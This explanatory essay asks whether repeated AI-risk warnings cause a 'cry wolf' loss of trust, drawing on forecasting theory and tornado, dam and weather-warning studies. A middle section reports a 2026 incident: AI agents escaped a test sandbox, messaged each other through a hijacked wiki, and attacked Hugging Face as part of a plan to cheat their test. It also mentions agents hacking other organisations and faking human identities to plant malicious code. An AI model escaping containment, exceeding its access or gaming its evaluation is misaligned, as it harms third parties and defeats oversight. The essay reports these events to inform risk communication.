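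Alexander's argument depends on AI being more like the drug than like the elections. AI is becoming more powerful, but the risk of catastrophe might not rise if defences improve as fast. One reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that enough well-meaning people with models trained on 10^26 FLOP could probably stop a bad actor with a 10^27 model, provided they had practised on earlier threats. In that case, AI would be like a drug to which the patient builds up a tolerance. Another reader questioned whether people with weaker models could stop someone with a much stronger one, and pointed out that the owners of the weaker models might be busy fighting one another. Both readers expected safe experience with today's models, so it can't settle their disagreement.

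### Can the defence excuse any number of alarms?

If "it just hasn't happened yet" is always a good answer, an advocate could give it forever. A reader raised this objection with Alexander, asking when the doctor should admit that the drug is harmless.

Another reader answered with an example. If you are 99% sure that something will happen within the next 1,000 days, and you think each day is equally likely, you should still be 98% sure after 500 days without it and about 50% sure after 990. By then, though, the chance that it happens the next day has risen from 0.1% to about 5%, because so few days are left. The silence is therefore evidence against the danger, as the critic says, but the advocate is also right that the immediate risk has grown.

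The example works because it has a last day. Yudkowsky's warnings have none, and neither did the mathematician Alan Turing's 1951 prediction, reported by ABC News, that AI would eventually take control from humans. People can have honest reasons for leaving out a date. Astronomers expect a large asteroid to hit the Earth eventually unless someone deflects it, but they can't say when. They can estimate how often such impacts happen by counting craters, whereas people who warn about AI risk have no past takeovers to count. They can still give a probability for each year, or name an AI ability that would make them much more worried, so that other people have something to check.

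The best answer to endless excuses is to score the forecasts. A common method, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Suppose a wolf comes on one day out of 20. Over those days, a boy who says 90% every day scores 0.77, a boy who always says 5% scores 0.0475, and a villager who always says 0% scores 0.05.

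Keeping score quickly exposes an alarmist, but it would take a very long record to distinguish the boy who was exactly right from the villager who denied that wolves exist. The problem is worse with extinction, because nobody would be left to record that the warning had come true.

One way around this is to score forecasts of more common events that follow from the same theory. If the boy thinks wolves are gathering beyond the ridge, he should expect tracks in the mud and the occasional dead sheep. An AI-risk advocate can predict when models will gain particular abilities, or how often they will deceive their testers. The self-grading of *AI 2027*'s forecasts is a record of this kind, but it mostly concerns how fast AI improves, and someone could predict that correctly and still be wrong about the danger.

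### Why the villagers may be right to stay in bed

Even when everyone is honest and understands the odds, the boy can be right to give a well-calibrated warning and the villagers right to ignore it, if they disagree about how bad losing the flock would be. Suppose a wasted trip costs $60. The boy thinks losing the flock would be 100 times as bad as that, and the villagers think it would be only 10 times as bad. By his reckoning the trip is worth making if the chance of a wolf is above 1%, and by theirs if it is above 10%. One night the chance is 5%. By his reckoning, the trip prevents an average loss of $300, so he should shout. By theirs, it prevents an average loss of $30, so they should stay in bed.

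Roulston and Smith point out that a forecaster who gives only a yes-or-no warning has assumed a cost-loss ratio for the audience. If the forecaster gives the probability instead, people can apply their own ratio. This also divides the work sensibly, because a boy who knows a lot about wolves may know very little about what the village loses when everyone abandons the harvest.

The remedy works less well for AI. A villager who stays in bed mostly risks his own sheep, but a company that decides a 5% risk is acceptable takes that risk for everyone, including people who would accept only a much smaller one. Those people have good reason to want a say in the decision, which publishing the probability doesn't give them.

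### Waiting for an alarm that nobody can doubt

Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *Crying wolf*, ran ten studies with 5,342 participants and found that people were reluctant to warn about unlikely, large-scale risks because they expected blame for being wrong. In one study, participants rated their willingness to warn at 5.25 out of 7 if they could stay anonymous and 4.56 if they had to give their names. If people are blamed every time they warn of something that doesn't happen, they will withhold some warnings that others would have wanted to hear.

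Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that the danger from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, will never become so obvious that people can act on it without risking embarrassment. He draws on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, who piped smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students on their own responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks this is because people don't want to look panicky. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave, but he expects no equivalent signal for AGI, so he thinks people should act on the warning signs they can already see.

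In *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts agrees that embarrassment makes people react too slowly, but she doubts that fire alarms solve this problem. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, people surrounded by actors stayed in the room even though a real alarm was also ringing. She expects concern about AI to grow gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few people speak up early despite the risk of looking silly. She notes that people came to take climate change, the ozone hole and nuclear weapons seriously without any single moment that made it acceptable to worry.

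Grace's picture is more hopeful than Yudkowsky's, but it makes the villagers' job harder. They will have to judge a long series of small, ambiguous signs, and they will disagree about which ones count as a wolf.

### A wolf the size of a chihuahua

*Should we cry "wolf"?*, a 2023 forum post, asks what shepherds should do about a real wolf that is the size of a chihuahua and unlikely to do much damage. If they shout "Wolf!", the villagers will expect a monster, feel cheated and ignore the next cry, though the village would get some practice. If the shepherds say nothing, they may get used to ignoring wolves and go on ignoring larger ones, up to a full-grown wolf. One reader replied that the villagers were raising these cubs themselves and showing them off at fairs, and that their main worry was unemployment among shepherds. Another suggested a more honest cry, "let's prepare for real wolf."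 This seems the best option because it doesn't exaggerate the danger from the small wolf.

The question stopped being hypothetical in July 2026. Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, reported that OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World*, reported that a METR investigation had found that 1,206 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that more than 700 had taken part in the attack.

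The known damage was small. Hugging Face said at the time that the intruders had reached a limited number of internal datasets and several credentials, and that it had found no tampering with its public models (Moyo, 2026, *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack*). More cases followed. Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar incident in August. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent invented human identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project.

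OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" to the company and the world. Cris Thomas, of the security company Semgrep, blamed OpenAI, because people had designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and kept it running after the warning signs appeared. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" as clickbait that treats software like a person, but takes the incidents seriously. Hussain (2026), in *Who’s afraid of ‘rogue AI’?*, sides with critics who call the incidents "limited failures" that don't prove AI could take over the internet. Hussain also suggests that the companies timed their disclosures as a publicity campaign for rules that only the largest companies could afford.

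The publicity theory fits the facts badly. Hugging Face, the victim, announced the break-in five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility, and METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation. Techdirt also reports that OpenAI seems to have known for months, without disclosing it, that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki as a message board. If OpenAI had wanted to advertise how dangerous its agents were, it would probably have disclosed that incident.

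Thomas is right that people were responsible, but that is little reassurance. AI-risk advocates have long warned that people would build systems they could not contain, and careless testing is one way for that to happen. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face as part of a plan to cheat on their test. They were not trying to seize power. The incidents are strong evidence that large groups of agents can escape, cooperate and break into other companies' systems without being asked to, but much weaker evidence that AI will try to take control from humans, or that it would succeed.

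How much people should change their minds depends on what they expected beforehand. Those who already expected badly secured tests to go wrong need not change their minds much, but anyone who thought agents would never do this should change theirs a lot. The villagers in Grimmelmann's fable avoided changing their minds by raising their standard after every sighting. Critics who call the July incidents limited could avoid that mistake by saying now what they would not call limited, such as an agent that gets past working guardrails and keeps its access while its operators try to shut it down. Advocates could give a date by which they expect that to happen, and lose some credibility if it doesn't.

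## What repeated false alarms do to the people who hear them

The rule that the boy should shout whenever p is above C/L assumes that the villagers always come. Roulston and Smith also worked out what he should do if false alarms make them less willing to. They call the probability that people act on a warning the compliance rate, q, and make it depend on the warning threshold, p_w, which is the chance of a wolf above which the boy shouts:

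q = p_w^λ

The exponent λ measures how much false alarms discourage the villagers from coming. If λ is 0, they always come. If λ is 1, the compliance rate equals the threshold, so a boy who shouts whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10% gets help one time in ten. If λ is 3, even a boy who waits for a 50% chance gets help only one time in eight.

The boy can now lose sheep by keeping quiet when there is a wolf, or by shouting so often that nobody comes. Suppose that λ is 1, that his estimates are accurate and spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and that running up the hill costs almost nothing compared with the flock. The share of losses he prevents is then

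p_w × (1 − p_w²)

The first factor is the chance that the villagers come, and the second is the share of wolves he shouts about. With a threshold of 10%, he shouts about 99% of the wolves but prevents only 10% of the losses, because hardly anyone listens. With a threshold of 90%, the villagers trust him, but he shouts about only 19% of the wolves and prevents 17% of the losses. The best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58%, which prevents 38% of the losses. Roulston and Smith note that Britain's Met Office used a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather.

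This is an important point in the critics' favor, because even an honest and accurate forecaster can warn too often, and can sometimes save more sheep by keeping quiet about a real danger. But the 58% comes from a formula that Roulston and Smith chose for its simplicity, and they say the true relationship between false alarms and compliance is poorly understood.

Raising the warning threshold helps most when the villagers are only slightly intolerant of false alarms and the boy is often nearly sure of a wolf. In one such case, with a cost-loss ratio of 1%, raising the threshold from 1% to about 30% cut the average cost by more than half. When the event was rare and the villagers very intolerant, the saving was below 5%, because such villagers respond only to near-certain warnings, which hardly ever come. Warnings of human extinction look more like this second case. An advocate who kept quiet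 until extinction was more likely than not would gain little trust and might lose most of the time available for preventing it.

Roulston and Smith recommend that forecasters publish the probability. A forecaster who does this has no threshold for issuing warnings to raise, which removes the reason for holding back as long as listeners keep believing the numbers.

### Numbers and bare advice

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied false alarms in the 1980s by threatening volunteers with painful shocks and then cancelling the shocks. Each false alarm made the warnings less credible, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. Later experiments have tested whether stating the odds helps.

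Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, divided 240 students into eight groups of 30 and had each student play 100 rounds of a game. In each round, players could pay for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. The chance of a loss changed from round to round and averaged 50%. In half the groups, protection cost 75 tokens, so players who knew only the average did best to take the risk, and advice to pay worked like an alarm. Players who got only the advice followed it 62% of the time when it told them to pay. When paying was the better choice, players who saw only the probability paid 88% of the time, and those who got both paid 82%.

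Wrong forecasts made players less likely to heed the next alarm whether or not they had seen a probability, but the effect was larger for those who had received advice without one. Bolton and Katok attribute this to the false certainty of such advice. An instruction to pay sounds like a prediction that the loss will happen, whereas an 80% chance allows that it might not. In a second experiment, they told players how they had calculated the advice, but found little evidence that this explanation could replace the probability.

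Advice without a probability did slightly better when it told players to do what they would have done anyway. But people who warn about AI usually want listeners to act differently, so they would probably do best to include a probability with their recommendation.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, varied the number of false alarms directly. Students managed an imaginary road maintenance company for 60 nights. Each night they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the roads froze, and most of them had a computer program to advise them. The researchers set the program to recommend salt at a 10% chance of freezing for some students, and at 20%, 30% or 40% for others. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, his doctoral dissertation, gives the full results for 354 students:

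| Chance of freezing that triggered the advice | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Freezes missed, out of 18 | Cost of always following the advice | Average trust, from 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $56,000 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $55,000 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $60,000 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $70,000 | 2.76 |

Students trusted the advice more when it gave fewer false alarms, as the fable would suggest. But a forecaster who aims only to be trusted can end up giving worse advice. The advice students trusted most, by a tiny margin, was the most expensive to follow because it missed 11 of the 18 freezes.

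In the experiment, reducing the false alarm ratio from 64% to 60% made no significant difference to students' compliance or the quality of their decisions. Telling them the chance of freezing improved both. The experiment did not test how people treat a reliable adviser, since even the lowest false alarm ratio was 53%.

### How long does the distrust last?

For *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024) recruited 2,000 people in the United Kingdom. Over ten imaginary seasons, participants said how much of a 500-point budget they would spend on protection against extreme weather. A third received accurate forecasts and another third received exaggerated ones. In the first nine seasons, the warnings to the second group put the chance of extreme weather at about 70% on average, when the true figure was about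 44%.

In the tenth season everyone received an accurate forecast. When it contained a warning, people who had heard exaggerated forecasts from the same source for nine seasons offered an average of 305 points, only 8% less than the 330 offered by those who had always heard accurate ones. The misled group still offered more when the stated chance was higher, and the stated chance affected their offers more than the number of false alarms they had heard.

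However, false alarms in the first three seasons reduced spending in the tenth about as much as recent ones did. If people treat AI warnings the same way, advocates cannot count on listeners forgetting a bad forecast from 2023, although the forecast may do advocates little harm.

The remaining participants received forecasts that often failed to warn of extreme seasons. They became more cautious whether or not they were warned, offering 349 points after a warning and 202 without one, compared with 330 and 170 in the accurate group. So false reassurance also affects how people respond to later forecasts. People who heard that AI agents would never break out of a test, and then read about the attack on Hugging Face, may give less weight to the next reassurance.

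### Three-quarters of tornado warnings are false

The players in these experiments risked a few pounds or dollars, while someone who ignores a tornado warning may die. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, so if false alarms destroy trust, the effect should be easy to see there.

The strongest evidence that the cry-wolf effect can cause deaths comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009), which compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found more deaths and injuries where the false alarm ratio was higher. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries.

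Simmons and Sutter found that earlier warnings reduced casualties about as much as fewer false alarms did, so warning less often would gain nothing if it also meant warning later. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that forecasters had since adopted a higher warning threshold, which led to fewer alarms but also more missed tornadoes and less time to take cover.

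Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe how people responded to the warnings. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people within about a month of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken shelter or any other precaution. The researchers estimated that a false alarm ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of acting.

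But most respondents seemed not to have noticed the false alarms. Nearly two-thirds rated their local frequency at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, although more than half the warnings in most of these areas had been false. People who thought false alarms were common were no less likely to act than anyone else. This is hard to reconcile with the fable, in which the villagers know how often they have climbed the hill for nothing. Perhaps people learn from false alarms without keeping count, or perhaps counties with many false alarms differ in some other way that affects whether people act. The sample was weak, because only 11% of the households responded, and the respondents were older and more often female than their neighbours.

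*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that a county's false alarm ratio for tornado warnings did not predict whether people said they had taken action after a warning. The paper used four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. On average, respondents guessed that 39% of local tornado warnings were false, but the true figure for their counties was about 87%. Those who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, possibly because people who respond to every warning remember more false alarms.

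False alarms also didn't seem to make people angry. Respondents mostly reported relief and gratitude. 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, while 38% said they would be more likely to second-guess it. These answers are weak evidence, because people often predict their own behaviour badly. Few respondents lived in counties with accurate warnings, which also made it hard to detect any benefit from accuracy.

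The tornado studies disagree about whether false alarms reduce compliance. Any effect is much weaker than in the fable, where two false alarms kept the whole village at home.

### The dam that has not failed

People in tornado country know what a tornado can do, but AI catastrophe has no precedent. Lim told Nautilus that people's responses to familiar tornado alarms may be a poor guide to how they would respond to an alarm about an unprecedented dam failure. The town of Carnation, Washington, has had eight dam-failure alarms.

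A dam failure could send a 30-foot wave through one town of about 2,000 people. In July 2020, a siren and a loudspeaker announced that the dam had failed. Residents believed it and fled, jamming the road out of town. A crew working on the warning system had set it off by accident. Seven more false alarms followed over about four years. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site on higher ground and found that nobody else was coming. Collienne Becker, who had expected to die during the first alarm, said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, though she knew waiting was probably the wrong decision.

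The director of the town's senior centre drew the opposite lesson, saying the false alarms had left her staff better prepared because they now understood how to evacuate. People in Hawaii also split after the false missile alert of 2018. At least one told researchers that he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be readier for the next alert. A false alarm can make people trust the siren less and still take the danger more seriously.

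People in both places also looked to their neighbours before deciding what to do. Roulston and Smith had expected this, noting that how many people heed a warning may depend on how they influence one another as well as on what each thinks of the forecaster. As in the smoke experiment, one person who stays calm can keep others in their seats. Distrust could spread in the same way to people who never heard the earlier alarms.

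### Too many sirens

Carnation has one siren, but AI warnings come from companies, academics, campaigners and journalists, so mobile phone alerts in the United States are a closer comparison. Officials sent more than 84,000 of them in the system's first decade, and different agencies had different thresholds for sending one. Jeannette Sutton, who studies disaster warnings, worries that people who receive too many alerts about missing persons will turn off all alerts on their phones and then miss a tornado warning.

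People who hear too many alarms can develop alarm fatigue and start to ignore them. Nautilus reports that it affects nurses in intensive care, where repeated false alarms can raise the risk of accidents and deaths. Even accurate alerts about missing people can make the public less likely to listen to a tornado forecaster. Similarly, someone who is tired of hearing about deepfakes and job losses may skip an article about AI escaping human control, even if its author has never made a bad prediction. An advocate can't do much about this by warning less often if everyone else keeps issuing warnings.

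### What the silent cost

Critics who list false alarms have no way to list the warnings that people decided not to give. Experiments by Caviola and colleagues show why there may be many. In one, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts who saw a 5% chance of an extremely dangerous virus emerging within three years. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, money that would be wasted if the virus never emerged. Participants were less willing to warn under their own names than anonymously, and more worried about being blamed (4.12 versus 2.90 on a seven-point scale).

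AI researchers have the same worry. The team asked 500 people who had published at leading machine learning conferences to imagine warning about AI. These researchers feared criticism more when the risk was unlikely but severe than when it was more likely but milder, even though the two risks were meant to be equally important to prepare for. All these answers are about imaginary situations, and a real expert with a job to lose might be even more cautious.

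Participants were much more willing to warn when others had already done so, but waiting for others doesn't solve the problem, because somebody has to speak first. If many experts privately think there is a 5% risk, each may keep quiet because the others do, and the public may take their silence as reassurance.

When someone had warned of a disaster that did not happen, people trusted them more and blamed them less if they had said beforehand how unlikely it was. An advocate who gives a modest probability therefore has some protection that one who sounds certain does not.

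### How much of this applies to AI?

Tornado warnings come from a single agency, and everyone can soon find out whether a tornado came. AI warnings often cover a period of years, so most have not yet had time to prove false, which should make the cry-wolf effect weaker. But listeners may judge the warnings before that period ends. The people Kevin Roose described at the DealBook Summit treat each release that passes without disaster as another false alarm, whether or not anyone had predicted a disaster from it.

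With so many speakers, it also matters whose credibility a false alarm damages. The experiments described here each used one source of forecasts, so they can't show whether a wrong prediction from StopAI makes people trust Geoffrey Hinton less. If it does, careful advocates will lose credibility because of other people's mistakes, and a good personal record will only partly protect them.

Opinion polls can't settle whether false alarms about AI are making people distrust later warnings. If concern about AI fell from one year to the next, people might have lost trust in the warnings, grown tired of the subject, or come to like the products. If concern rose, false alarms might still have lowered it, but by less than some alarming incident raised it. A general question about concern also lumps together people who fear for their jobs and people who fear extinction.

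An experiment could separate these causes. Researchers could show a random half of participants a failed forecast about AI, then give everyone the same new warning, from either the same forecaster or a stranger. If people who had seen the failed forecast trusted only the forecaster less, the damage would be limited to that person. If they also trusted the stranger less, Ó hÉigeartaigh would be right to fear a backlash against the whole movement.
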